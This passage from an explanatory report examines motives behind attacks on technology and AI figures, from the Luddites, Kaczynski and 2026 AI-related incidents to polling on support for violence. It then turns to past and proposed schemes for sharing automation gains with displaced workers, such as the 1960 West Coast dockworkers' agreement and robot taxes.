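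People can have an open political channel and still not get what they want. Britain passed a new law on animal experiments in 1986, after years of campaigning, but it regulated experiments that many campaigners wanted to abolish. Parliament had heard their case and decided against abolition. If channels count as closed whenever an attacker felt ignored, every attack will appear to have closed channels behind it, and the idea can't help explain why attacks happen.

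Attackers' beliefs about public opinion may also matter. In *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, McCauley and Moskalenko (2026) recommend promoting non-violent activism and paying more attention to how people perceive mass opinion, which can encourage or discourage political violence. On this view, a movement's peaceful majority can influence its fringe by condemning attacks, even if it cannot control the people who might commit them.

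### Lubrano's three kinds of grievance

Theories of radicalization apply to any cause, so they don't explain why someone would target a geneticist. Lubrano's framework sorts grievances by what people think technology threatens, using definitions published by ICCT, a counterterrorism research institute in The Hague. Material grievances concern work and income, such as the croppers' fear of the shearing frame. Ontological grievances concern what it means to be human, and arise when people feel that technology is cutting them off from each other and from nature. Existential grievances are fears that a technology, such as nuclear power, genetic engineering or AI, will destroy humanity.

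Lubrano links a particularly violent strain of extremism to existential fears about technology. That makes sense, because people with a material grievance can often settle for money or a job, while someone who expects technology to end humanity gains nothing from a settlement that lets it continue. Such a person may also believe that killing one researcher would save billions. But far more people who expect the end of humanity have written papers, lobbied politicians or changed careers than have turned to violence.

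In this framework, extremists tend to see technology as a single "mega-machine" in which every part supports the rest. Lubrano therefore expects them to keep attacking both the infrastructure the system depends on and the people who represent it. Extremists target researchers for work they believe keeps the system going, whatever the researchers have done personally. The framework also predicts that the preferred targets will change as new technologies come to symbolize progress, which would explain a move from computers to nanotechnology and then to AI.

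Lubrano's book *Stop the Machines* (2025) identifies insurrectionary anarchists, eco-extremists and eco-fascists as the main groups behind anti-technology ideology. Their causes include class struggle against "techno-elites", white supremacy and the defense of nature. These groups all hate technology, but their aims differ too much for unequal gains from it to be the main complaint of all of them.

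### Veilleux-Lepage on accountability, speed and targets

In 2026 Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, extended Lubrano's work to AI. Veilleux-Lepage sorts grievances by whether the harm occurs in the economy, in the use of state power, or in people's private lives. The main addition is a theory of how harm from an automated system could lead to violence against people who had little to do with it.

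The theory begins with the accountability gap, which arises when an automated system harms someone and no particular person can be held responsible. Suppose a program wrongly cuts off a disabled man's benefits. The caseworker didn't make the decision, the programmers had never heard of him, and the official who bought the program knew nothing about his case. Veilleux-Lepage argues that people in his position look for someone to blame, and may settle on whoever is most visible, such as a chief executive or a councilor who approved a data center.

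Veilleux-Lepage thinks speed makes this worse, because a company can introduce an AI system in months, while courts, retraining programs and new laws take years. People harmed in the meantime may have no way to get help or redress, even though nobody intended that.

Veilleux-Lepage also expects target substitution, in which attackers shift to easier targets when the first ones become well protected. If executives hire bodyguards, researchers and local officials may face more danger. There is some evidence for this from other kinds of terrorism. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found in 1993 that metal detectors in airports had reduced hijackings, but other kinds of hostage-taking had increased.

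Together these ideas predict attacks by people who belong to no movement and may hold almost any political views. The attackers could include workers who have lost their jobs, relatives of people harmed by AI, or AI researchers who have come to think their own work is catastrophic. Veilleux-Lepage acknowledges that no AI researcher is known to have planned or committed such violence.

The theory hasn't been tested against a representative set of cases, and Veilleux-Lepage doesn't claim to predict how often attacks will happen. Veilleux-Lepage argues only that widespread grievances are necessary for this violence, not that they are sufficient. That is a sensible answer to the objection that almost none of the people unhappy about AI attack anyone, but it means the theory is little help in identifying the few who will.

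Even the claim that grievances are necessary is hard to test, because Veilleux-Lepage counts imagined grievances as well as real ones. In 2020, people who believed that 5G phone masts spread COVID-19 attacked about 90 masts in Britain, although the masts had harmed nobody. Including such cases makes sense, since people act on what they believe. But nearly every attacker can name some grievance, so it is hard to imagine a case that would count against the theory.

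Research on political violence has long found that people are more likely to act when they can name a culprit. Veilleux-Lepage accepts this, but argues that an accountability gap, where there is no culprit to name, is also dangerous because people will find a substitute. They might instead give up, like the respondents in the British study who thought the division of rewards was unjust but that nobody could change it. It will remain unclear which reaction is more common until someone compares people harmed by automated decisions with people harmed by identifiable officials.

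Violence against technology doesn't require rapid change. The Luddites and the Swing rioters often attacked kinds of machine that had been in use for decades. These cases are consistent with Veilleux-Lepage's theory, which treats speed as multiplying other grievances, but they suggest that slowing a technology down wouldn't be enough to prevent violence.

### What the attackers wanted

The best-known attacks before the AI boom differ widely in how much harm they did and in the reasons the attackers gave.

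| Attackers | Place and dates | Harm to people | Main stated motive | Were unequal benefits a stated motive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Kaczynski | United States, 1978–1995 | 3 killed, 23 injured | Human freedom | Hardly |
| CLODO | France, 1980–1983 | None known | Computers as tools of control | Partly |
| Animal-rights extremists | Mainly Britain and the United States, 1980s–2000s | Several injured | Animal suffering | No |
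| Earth Liberation Front | Mainly the United States, 1990s–2000s | No deaths | Destruction of nature for profit | Partly |
| Individualists Tending to the Wild | Mexico and later Chile, from 2011 | Several injured, at least one killing claimed | Wild nature | No |
| Two Italian anarchists | Genoa, 2012 | 1 wounded | Nuclear danger and the power of science | No |

Kaczynski targeted computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives as representatives of a system that he thought was destroying human freedom. The three people he killed were a computer store owner, an advertising executive and the head of a timber industry group. In one passage of his 1995 manifesto, *Industrial Society and Its Future*, he came close to the idea of elite capture, writing that a tiny elite might control the machines and have no further use for everyone else. But a fairer division of the gains would not have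 satisfied him, because he wanted to destroy modern technology. He warned revolutionaries not to make social justice a goal because enforcing it would require that technology.

Kaczynski also complained that peaceful channels were closed to him. His manifesto claims that publishers would probably have ignored it if he had been peaceful, and that to make a lasting impression "we've had to kill people". Thousands of writers have trouble getting published without turning to violence, so this was more an excuse than an explanation. In a private journal in 1971, years before his first attack, he had described his motive as "simply personal revenge".

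Individualists Tending to the Wild, a Mexican group that drew on Kaczynski's ideas, carried out 13 attacks from 2011 to 2013, mostly against universities. One of them injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology in August 2011. The group objected to nanotechnology, partly because it feared that tiny self-copying machines could escape and destroy life on Earth. It also claimed to have killed a biotechnology researcher from Mexico's national university, but such groups have reason to claim crimes they didn't commit. In 2017 it claimed an attack in Santiago that injured Óscar Landerretche, the head of Chile's state copper company, Codelco, and accused him of offenses against the Earth. Codelco's profits go to the public treasury, so accusing the company of private enrichment would have been odd.

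In May 2012 two anarchists, Alfredo Cospito and Nicola Gai, shot Roberto Adinolfi, the head of the nuclear engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare, in the leg in Genoa. In their statement, they predicted a European disaster like the one at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, and condemned Adinolfi for saying that the Fukushima accident itself had killed nobody. They also accused science of pushing humanity toward "self destruction and slavery". They combined the types of grievance that Lubrano calls existential and ontological, and said little about who earned money from nuclear power.

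CLODO, whose name roughly means the Committee for Liquidating or Subverting Computers, attacked property rather than people, damaging the offices of computer companies around Toulouse. Its members said they worked with computers themselves, which would make them an early example of the insiders Veilleux-Lepage worries about. They called the computer the favorite tool of the dominant, used to exploit people, keep files on them and repress them. Of the six cases, this is the closest to elite capture, but the group's main objection was to the power computers gave governments and companies.

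Animal-rights extremists did more to frighten individual scientists. Groups such as the Animal Rights Militia and a British network that called itself the Justice Department threatened and attacked researchers for years, and several gave up their work. An attack on a scientist in Bristol in 1990 injured a baby nearby. In 2001 attackers beat Brian Cass, the head of the animal-testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences, outside his home. Medical research can benefit almost everyone, and although campaigners often accused such companies of profiting from cruelty, they would have considered a free medicine tested on animals just as wrong.

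Some campaigners also targeted firms that did business with the laboratories, to cut the laboratories off from services they needed. These firms were probably easier to reach as well, which makes the shift look like target substitution. But because the campaigners had another reason for it, a shift to easier targets is not enough to show that better security was the cause.

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) avoided attacks on people in principle. Under its guidelines, members were to take precautions against harming anyone and to inflict economic damage on those who profited from destroying nature. The FBI estimated that the ELF and the Animal Liberation Front together committed more than 600 crimes from 1996 to early 2002, causing over $43 million in damage. The ELF objected partly to the profits, but sharing them more widely would not have resolved its objection to the destruction itself.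 The fire at Michigan State University was closer to a protest over who benefits.

### How much elite capture explains

One way to judge the role of elite capture is to ask whether the attackers would have stopped if everyone had received an equal share of the gains. Kaczynski, the Mexican group, the animal-rights extremists and the men who shot Adinolfi would almost certainly have continued, and the Earth Liberation Front probably would have too. CLODO is harder to judge, because computers might have seemed less like a tool of the powerful if everyone had owned one. The attackers did hate elites, but mostly for what they controlled or destroyed. None of the six asked for money, lower prices or access.

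The displaced workers of the early nineteenth century, by contrast, wanted work and better pay, and some stopped their sabotage when they got it. *Against Technology*, a Physics Today review of a book about the Luddites and their modern namesakes, makes the same contrast and notes that neo-Luddites are usually motivated by ideology and rarely by job security alone. Elite capture explains the workers' sabotage much better than later attacks on scientists, although the workers probably cared more about their lost wages than about anyone else's profits.

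Machine-breaking also had more public support than Kaczynski's bombings. Thousands of people took part, and nobody in Nottinghamshire would denounce a Luddite. Kaczynski acted alone, and his own brother reported him to the FBI. Most people can understand why a neighbor would break a machine to keep a job, even if they disapprove, but very few would shelter someone who kills strangers to bring down industrial society.

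People who have lost their livelihood sometimes kill, as the croppers who shot William Horsfall did. But this was one killing in a campaign that mainly targeted machines, and Horsfall was a local mill owner rather than a distant symbol of technology.

The six cases may also understate economic motives, because they include only what researchers already classify as attacks on technology. If a worker kills a manager after losing a job to a machine, police will probably record it as workplace violence. The United States had 17,865 workplace homicides from 1992 to 2019. Many occurred during robberies, and the total doesn't show how many, if any, were motivated by automation.

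## Threats and attacks connected with AI since 2025

People who have threatened or attacked others over AI have often given a reason in a note, a letter or graffiti, but few of these reasons concern who gets the money. The table lists the main incidents from September 2025 to early December 2026.

| Date | Incident | Reason given | What is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Arson on power lines in southeast Berlin | A technology park's work for armies and police | Anonymous claim of responsibility |
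| November 2025 | Reported threat to OpenAI staff in San Francisco | His former group fears extinction | No injuries |
| January 2026 | Attack on power cables in southwest Berlin | Fossil fuels and AI's use of energy | The Vulkangruppe claimed it |
| April 6, 2026 | Shots at Ron Gibson's home in Indianapolis | "No Data Centers" | No suspect identified that month |
| April 10, 2026 | Firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco | Extinction | Suspect pleaded not guilty |
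| April 12, 2026 | Gunfire near Altman's home | None known | Two arrests, no known link to AI |
| Reported August 2026 | Death threats to a township treasurer in Michigan | A planned data center | Treasurer resigned |
| Reported September 2026 | AI laboratory ransacked | Graffiti against data centers | Motive unclear |
| November 2026 | Threat in South Korea to blow up Anthropic's headquarters | Frustration with a chatbot | Apparently a joke |

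### Fear of extinction

The Altman case has produced the most serious charges. FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges in a sworn statement, *Criminal Complaint*, that a 20-year-old Texan threw a firebomb at two neighboring houses that Altman owns and set a driveway gate on fire. About an hour and a half later, the man allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. No one was injured.

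Police found a three-part document on him. According to Villalobos, the first part advocated killing and listed the names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. The second discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

The suspect faces state charges that include attempted murder. He is also charged in federal court with attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a term that covers firebombs in federal law. The U.S. Attorney's Office said it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that he meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

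*Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned the accused man's hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him. The call alone is weak evidence of a conspiracy. His lawyers were then seeking to move the state case into mental-health treatment. By a hearing on July 8 they had set that aside for the time being, although the court heard that he had a qualifying diagnosis, according to ABC7 San Francisco. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for August 19 to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

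The suspect had also taken part in lawful activism. His public defender told the Associated Press (2026) that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a briefing by a security research organization, reports that he had joined a group that wants to pause AI development and had posted regularly in its online forum. The group distanced itself from the attack. Schuurman and Carthy found that only a quarter of violent extremists had a background in peaceful activism, so the suspect, if guilty, would be in the minority.

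If he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, his stated motive explains only part of what happened. Psychosis might explain why he acted, and the debate about whether AI could cause human extinction might explain his choice of target.

Earlier, in November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because a man formerly associated with Stop AI, a group that blockades AI companies' offices, had reportedly talked of harming employees. Stop AI had itself warned the police and the companies. It said the man had assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence.

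### Local burdens

Someone fired at the front door of City-County Councilor Ron Gibson's home shortly before 1 a.m., while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep. Police called the shooting "an isolated, targeted incident", according to CBS News, and the FBI joined the investigation. Gibson had supported a data center and continued to do so after the shooting. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) noted that opposition to data centers was widespread in the county but had not previously turned violent.

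The three-word note on the doorstep fits almost any complaint about a data center. Whoever wrote it may have been worried about electricity bills, noise, the neighborhood's history or AI in general. Until the police find the gunman, "local burdens" is only a reasonable guess at the motive.

Threats against local officials are more common than attacks. Gizchina's *Rising Tensions* (2026) describes a township treasurer in Michigan who resigned in tears at a public meeting after receiving death threats over a huge data center planned for her small town. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports arrests of residents at public meetings. Such arrests aren't evidence of violence, since police can remove people for speaking out of turn.

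American officials were already receiving many threats before data centers became controversial. Hiller (2026), of Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative, reports that hostility toward local officials has stayed high since 2022. The initiative has surveyed more than 6,500 local officials and recorded over 2,000 incidents of threats and harassment on all subjects. Princeton SPIA (2026), the school that houses the initiative, says threats against officials spiked in 2025. Some of the people now threatening councilors over data centers might have threatened them over something else a few years ago.

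The Soufan Center sees the threats to local officials as confirming Veilleux-Lepage's prediction of target substitution, in which attackers switch to less protected targets. The dates don't support this well, because the shots at Gibson's home came four days before the firebomb at Altman's and so can't have been a response to tighter security after that attack. Many companies had already increased protection for executives after a killing in New York in December 2024, so some substitution is possible. A simpler explanation is that councilors, unlike chief executives, vote on data centers. Anger also seems to fall mainly on elected officials in Spain, where American companies are building data centers in the region of Aragon.

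### War, surveillance and technology as such

The two Berlin attacks did the most damage. In September 2025, arson on two pylons cut power to about 50,000 customers in the southeast of the city. An anonymous letter said the target was the Adlershof technology park and accused companies there of serving the military and the police. In January 2026, an attack claimed by the Vulkangruppe left homes in the southwest without power for days in freezing weather.

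Surveillance has provoked smaller acts of sabotage. In several American states, people have destroyed roadside cameras made by Flock Safety, which read license plates and use AI to identify cars. Many critics object that immigration authorities can get the data. In June 2025, protesters in Los Angeles burned several Waymo driverless taxis during demonstrations against immigration raids. The taxis also carry cameras, but they were within easy reach too, and it is hard to say how many of the people burning them had an opinion about AI.

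In *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, Wilkins reported in September 2026 that intruders had wrecked an AI laboratory and left graffiti urging people to "burn the data centers". Wilkins connects the episode with growing anxiety about an AI doomsday, but someone angry about war, water or jobs could just as easily have written the slogan.

Few of these people have made a general case against modern technology, which anti-technology extremism requires. Someone who smashes a license plate camera, for example, may not object to other technology. The Vulkangruppe has come closest to making such a case.

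### Jobs and wealth

The Soufan Center collected social media posts against AI and found that many expressed fear that it would concentrate wealth in the hands of a few dozen people. Worries about automation often came with a general hostility to corporations. A small but growing number of the comments were violent.

Yet no attacker in the table cited losing a job as a reason, and only one statement clearly shows resentment of the rich. In its letter, the Vulkangruppe apologized to the less wealthy residents of southwest Berlin and expressed little pity for the owners of villas. But its complaint was about energy and the climate, and a fairer division of AI's profits would have left the gas plants and data centers running.

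In the Altman case, too, the evidence so far suggests a fear of extinction, which sharing OpenAI's profits wouldn't calm. The suspect's alleged list included investors, which could suggest hostility to wealth, but investors also fund the research that he allegedly feared. Elite capture may still matter in a broader sense. Altman and a few others make decisions that could affect everyone, and a person who fears the result might resent their power without caring about their money. The affidavit passages that Villalobos quotes don't settle this, because the affidavit includes only what was needed to justify an arrest.

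Elite capture explains much of the anger about AI but, on present evidence, little of the violence. The conclusion about violence could easily change, because it rests on only four attacks. If a quarter of all people who attack over AI did so because of jobs or wealth, the chance of finding none of them in four attacks would be about one in three (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). The cases so far rule out the possibility that nearly every attacker is a displaced worker, but a substantial minority could be.

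### The killing of Brian Thompson

The best recent example of violence over elite capture had little to do with AI. On December 4, 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, outside a hotel in Manhattan. Five days later police arrested Luigi Mangione, who pleaded not guilty. In a handwritten note that police say they found on him, the writer accused health insurers of abusing the country "for immense profit", which is close to a definition of elite capture.

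Millions of Americans have had an insurer refuse to pay for care. Mangione is accused of killing over such refusals, but UnitedHealthcare says he was never its customer. Someone can therefore act on a grievance that mainly belongs to other people, as McCauley and Moskalenko's "caring-compelled" type does.

AI came up in the arguments after the killing. In 2023, families of dead patients had sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an error-prone algorithm to cut off nursing care. The company denied that the tool made coverage decisions. This is the kind of accountability gap that Veilleux-Lepage describes, but there is no good evidence that the algorithm was a motive for the killing.

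The public reaction alarmed executives most. Tens of thousands of people responded with laughing faces to the company's Facebook announcement of the death, and supporters later gave more than $1 million to Mangione's defense. The man accused of attacking Altman received similar messages of support, though The Soufan Center found far fewer of them. That may be because nobody died, because AI companies have harmed fewer people than health insurers have, or because people are less familiar with the fear of extinction than with medical bills.

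### How many people support violence?

People often cite a December 2024 Emerson College poll as evidence that young Americans approve of killing executives. Emerson asked 1,000 registered voters whether the actions of the person who killed UnitedHealthcare's chief executive were acceptable. Overall, 17 percent called them acceptable and 68 percent unacceptable. Among voters aged 18 to 29, 41 percent called them acceptable and 40 percent unacceptable.

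There were probably fewer than 200 voters in that age group, which gives a margin of error of at least seven points. Inattentive respondents are a bigger problem. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022), by Sean Westwood and colleagues, showed how badly they can distort such polls. Westwood's team described a specific attack, asked people whether it was justified, and used a simple factual question to check whether they had been paying attention. Earlier surveys had put support for partisan violence at a median of 18.5 percent. In four experiments with 4,904 people, the team found a median of 2.9 percent, and at most about 7 percent on generous assumptions. Nearly everyone wanted prosecutors to charge the attacker.

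Random clicking has this effect because so few people really approve of violence. Two of the five possible answers to Emerson's question meant "acceptable", so someone choosing at random would pick one of them 40 percent of the time. If 3 percent of attentive people approve and a fifth of the sample clicks at random, measured approval will be about 10 percent (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 40), more than three times the real figure.

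The result for young voters is close to what random answers would produce. If everyone had clicked at random, about 40 percent would have said "acceptable", 40 percent "unacceptable" and 20 percent neither. The actual figures were 41, 40 and 19. Young voters didn't necessarily all answer at random, since a real split in opinion could look the same, and more of them chose "somewhat" than "completely" acceptable. But Emerson found some respondents through an online panel, and young people's answers in such panels can be unreliable. In one test that Pew Research described in 2024, 12 percent of adults under 30 in an opt-in survey said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

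Westwood's findings don't fully refute the Emerson result. They concern violence between supporters of rival parties, and Thompson's killing drew unusual sympathy. Emerson also asked about a real, well-known act, which avoids some of the vagueness that Westwood criticized in earlier surveys. The share of attentive young voters who approved of the killing was probably higher than 3 percent.

Some of those who told Emerson that the killing was acceptable may have meant that they understood the anger behind it. In a poll by NORC at the University of Chicago that same month, about seven in ten adults said that insurers' profits or refusals to pay bore at least some real responsibility for the killing, and about eight in ten said the killer did. Many people evidently blamed both. People who call a past killing acceptable also don't necessarily want another, and are even less likely to commit one.

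### Are these the new Luddites?

Commentators have compared opponents of AI with the Luddites since well before the April attacks. The journalist Brian Merchant made the fullest case in his 2023 book *Blood in the Machine*. He argues that the Luddites were fighting owners who used machines to degrade their work, and that gig workers and artists now face something similar. The literary scholar Steven Jones traces the later history of the word "Luddite" in his book *Against Technology*. He rejects the idea that neo-Luddites, whose motives are mostly ideological, are the Luddites' heirs.

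Merchant mainly describes workers, and the comparison suits them. An illustrator whose clients now use an image generator has much the same complaint as a knitter undercut by cheap goods from wide frames. But today's workers have sued, lobbied and gone on strike. American video game performers struck for almost a year from July 2024 and won rules on consent and pay for digital copies of their voices and movements. Knitters in 1811 couldn't legally form a union to strike for such terms.

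The people accused of violence resemble the Luddites much less. Luddites acted in crowds drawn from a single trade, and their neighbors kept their secrets. They often spared the frames of employers who paid the full rate. The suspect in the Altman attack had no trade to defend, as far as anyone knows, and organizations that shared his fears condemned the attack. The Indianapolis gunman at least made a demand that a council could meet. Nothing suggests that a community is protecting him, though the lack of an arrest in April doesn't rule it out.

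The comparison with the Luddites is misleading when people use it to explain the attacks, because it implies that displaced workers are behind them and makes an attempted killing sound like an extreme form of wage bargaining. It is more useful as a warning, because the Luddites turned to sabotage after their petitions had failed. If today's illustrators and voice actors lost their lawsuits and their right to strike, their situation would be closer to the Luddites' in 1811.

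### What so few incidents can show

Two attacks on homes in four days are weak evidence of a wave, even though they looked like the start of one. Suppose a strict count finds no such attacks in 2025 and two in 2026. If the danger was the same in both years and the attacks were independent, there was a one in four chance that both would fall in 2026. Luck would become an unlikely explanation at about five attacks in 2026 and none in 2025, when the chance would be one in 32.

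Attacks are also hard to count. Many reports described the gunfire near Altman's home on April 12 as a second attack on him, and the title of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article refers to "attacks". But police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun, and OpenAI told Fox News (2026) that there was no sign that anyone had targeted the house. Excluding this incident reduces the number of violent incidents at Altman's home from two to one.

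Prosecutors have linked several killings, including that of a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025, to the Zizians, a small group whose members came partly from circles concerned with AI risk. The alleged motives seem to have had little to do with AI. Including these deaths in a count of AI-related violence because of the group's background would therefore give a higher total than counting only attacks motivated by AI.

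Threats outnumber attacks, but counts of threats depend more on who is recording them than counts of attacks do. AFP's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) describes a man who told Anthropic's chatbot that he would blow up the company's headquarters, apparently as a joke after its answers annoyed him. If he had said this to a colleague, neither the police nor an international news agency would probably have heard about it. If the share of threats that come to light rises from one in ten to three in ten, the recorded number triples even if people are no angrier than before.

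Official warnings are evidence of what officials fear and should not be counted as incidents. *The AI boom is turning public meetings into crime scenes*, an opinion column in The Blaze, cites a Philadelphia police intelligence bulletin that said domestic extremists were "likely interested" in attacking AI data centers but conceded that there was no specific information about any plans in the city. The column accuses the authorities of inflating a vague threat to justify surveillance. *How Trump and Tech Elites Are Branding AI Resistance as Terrorism*, an episode of the podcast Unruly Subjects, makes a similar charge from the activists' side. Both critics have an interest in playing the danger down, as police have in playing it up.

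Online threats are also a poor guide to what happens offline. The Soufan Center found that the most frequent threat was to sabotage data centers, but the two most serious American cases of 2026 involved people's homes. The incidents show that local officials are at risk as well as famous executives, and that fear of extinction can be a motive, or at least a stated one. There are too few incidents to show whether the danger is growing, or how much it would fall if AI companies shared more of their gains.

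## Sharing income and ownership with people who lose work

Employers have sometimes paid workers to accept machines that threatened their jobs. In October 1960, the longshoremen's union on the US West Coast agreed to let shipping companies bring in almost any labor-saving machine in return for a fund, a pay guarantee and early retirement. The contract specified sums and conditions, which most plans for sharing the gains from AI still don't do.

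### The dockworkers' bargain

In the 1950s longshoremen loaded most cargo by hand, under work rules they had won through repeated strikes. A sling load could not exceed 2,100 pounds, and eight men worked each hold even when four were enough. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes four men drinking coffee and playing cards while the other four worked. The union's leaders, under its president Harry Bridges, came to think they could only delay mechanization. In 1957 they informally decided to let employers buy out the rules (Keesling 1979, *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*).

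The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) sets out what employers agreed to pay. They had already set aside $1.5 million, and they promised another $5 million a year for five and a half years, for a total of $29 million. The union called $3 million of each year's payment the men's "share of the machine" and treated the other $2 million as payment for giving up the old work rules. The fund paid for early retirement, death and disability benefits. It would also top up a man's pay if machines, rather than a slump in trade, cut his work below a guaranteed level, which Carlsson puts at 35 hours a week.

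This was close to a credible commitment, because either side could take a dispute to an arbitrator and the employers still needed the men. The men also had something to lose, since a stoppage that broke the agreement could reduce the employers' payments by up to $13,650 a day.

The guarantee and benefits covered only men who were "fully registered" when the union signed. Partly registered men, casual workers and anyone who joined later got nothing from the fund, though the machines would affect them for longer. Older men did well, and those over 62 could retire early with $7,920. Younger men were more critical, and over a third of voting members rejected the deal. The writer Eric Hoffer, then a longshoreman, said his generation had no right to sell conditions that an earlier one had handed down. Carlsson, who is also critical of the deal, estimates that the industry saved about $200 million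 by 1966, so the fund amounted to about 15 cents for each dollar saved.

For several years the men lost little work to the machines. Trade boomed, partly because of the Vietnam War, and longshoremen worked about 12 percent more hours in 1966 than in 1960, according to Keesling's figures. By 1963 the union itself was demanding faster mechanization, according to Air Freight News (2023). When the contract ended, $13 million was left in the fund, and the union voted to pay most of it out as $1,200 bonuses to 10,000 men. The next contract provided $34.5 million over five years and raised the retirement payment to $13,000, but dropped the pay guarantee.

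Then shipping companies switched to containers. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* gives an example in which containers cut the longshore work on a ship from 11,088 hours to about 850. By 1970 total hours had fallen 26 percent from their 1966 level, and the men no longer had the guarantee they had negotiated for a drop in work like this.

In July 1971, 15,000 longshore workers began a strike that closed the ports for a total of 134 days. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1974), containers were central to the dispute because the union wanted its own members to pack and unpack them. The settlement guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week and, for the first time, guaranteed partly registered men 18 hours' pay. By 1977 the ports handled nearly three times as much cargo as in 1960 with half the hours of work. Labor cost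 per hour had risen from $4.13 to $15.53, well ahead of inflation, so the workers who still had work had gained a good deal.

### Why the docks and the Luddites are hard to compare

Some Luddites broke machines after their petitions for protection failed, while the longshoremen, who got a share of the savings, did not. Too much else differed between the two groups to conclude that sharing prevented sabotage. The longshoremen had a legal union that could close every port on the coast, and their trade was growing, while the Luddites faced a slump and high food prices. The West Coast docks had also been free of coastwide strikes since 1948, so the agreement can't have started this strike-free period, though it may have prolonged it.

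The East Coast docks are a better comparison, because workers there faced the same machines in the same country. Their longshoremen's union strongly resisted automation, as Levinson (2012) explains in *Strife on the Waterfront*. It eventually won a guaranteed annual income for members who lost hours to containers, and a tax on containers still funded it in 2005. East Coast workers therefore got a share by resisting, and their dispute also ended in a contract. Both coasts had a union that employers couldn't ignore, which may have mattered more than how generous the first offer was.

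The West Coast deal also left out jobs that nobody had thought were at risk. Computers took over the planning of ship loads, and warehouses moved miles inland, so the union kept fighting over who should do that work. Levinson wrote after a 2012 strike by a few hundred port clerks had disrupted about $1 billion of trade a day. An agreement about AI could have the same problem if its list of jobs at risk turned out to be wrong.

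### Promises made under threat

The longshoremen could enforce a contract, but a promise made by the people who run the government is harder to enforce. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, used this problem to explain why nineteenth-century elites gave poor people the vote, although poor voters were likely to tax them. Paying the poor to stay calm would have been cheaper, but they had no reason to believe the payments would continue once the danger of revolution had passed.

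In their model, the poor can overthrow the rulers only in some years, for example when they are well organized. In those years the rulers may offer money. In calm years nothing forces them to pay, so they don't. Rearranged into simpler notation, the condition for payments to prevent a revolt is

*y* + *T* × [1 − *β*(1 − *q*)] ≥ *r*

Here *y* is a poor person's yearly income without payments, *T* is the most the rulers can add to it, and *r* is the yearly income a poor person would have after a revolt. *q* is the chance that any later year will be threatening, and *β* is how much people value next year's income compared with this year's. The part in square brackets is the fraction of a permanent payment that the rulers' promise is worth.

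Suppose the poor earn 100 a year, the rulers can add 40, a revolt would bring the poor 120, and *β* is 0.9. If the threat of revolt returns in six years out of ten, the rulers' promise is worth 64 percent of a permanent payment. The poor can then expect the equivalent of 125.6 a year (100 + 40 × 0.64), so they accept. If the threat returns in only two years out of ten, they can expect only 111.2, so they revolt. They accept the promise only if the threat returns in at least about 44 percent of years. Giving the poor the vote prevents the revolt, because they can then vote themselves the full 40 every year and have 140.

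So rulers can more easily pay off the poor when the poor threaten them often, because the rulers will have to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent by 1927. The timing fits their theory, but it also fits others they discuss, such as a change in the elite's values or pressure from the middle class. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) discussed the commitment problem at length when it awarded them and Simon Johnson a Nobel prize.

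The model assumes that the poor act as a single group and that a revolt always succeeds, but neither is true of scattered attacks on individuals. Someone who throws a firebomb at an executive's house can't take over the company's wealth, so in the model such attacks give the company's owners no reason to share it.

A strike is workers' lawful counterpart to a revolt, and AI could weaken it. If a company can replace striking copywriters with software, a strike will seldom hurt it, which lowers *q*. In the example, a fall in *q* from 0.6 to 0.2 makes the company's promise too weak to accept. But AI could also reduce what the copywriters would win by striking, which lowers *r*. If *r* falls below 100, the company doesn't need to offer them anything.

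People who expect AI to take over their work have a reason to seek binding terms early, while employers still need them. A pledge to share profits in ten years is worth little if they can't enforce it by then. Some workers may instead gain power, at least for a while. Electricians who wire data centers, for example, could badly delay an AI company by striking. People who lose their jobs can also still vote, so losing bargaining power at work needn't leave them powerless.

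### How high should a robot tax be?

A government could protect some wages by taxing the machines that compete with workers. *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) calculates how high such a tax should be if the government weighs inequality against lost output. MIT Economics' *Should we tax robots?* reports the result as 1 to 3.7 percent of a robot's value. On a $100,000 robot, that is $1,000 to $3,700, which would rarely stop a company from buying one.

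The calculation assumes that the government taxes the affected firms at a flat rate and also has an income tax whose rate can vary with earnings. The income tax can greatly narrow the gap between winners and losers, so the robot tax has less of the gap to close. The range also assumes that US income taxes stay as they are. If AI lowered wages across many more occupations than robots have, the best robot tax rate could be different.

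Costinot and Werning show that the best robot tax may fall as automation deepens and inequality rises. It depends on how much good a slightly higher tax would do, and a more unequal country doesn't always benefit more from one. Their formula includes gains and losses in income, but not the harm done by a riot or the anger of someone whose trade has disappeared. The money from a robot tax reaches displaced workers only if the law requires it.

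### What AI developers have proposed

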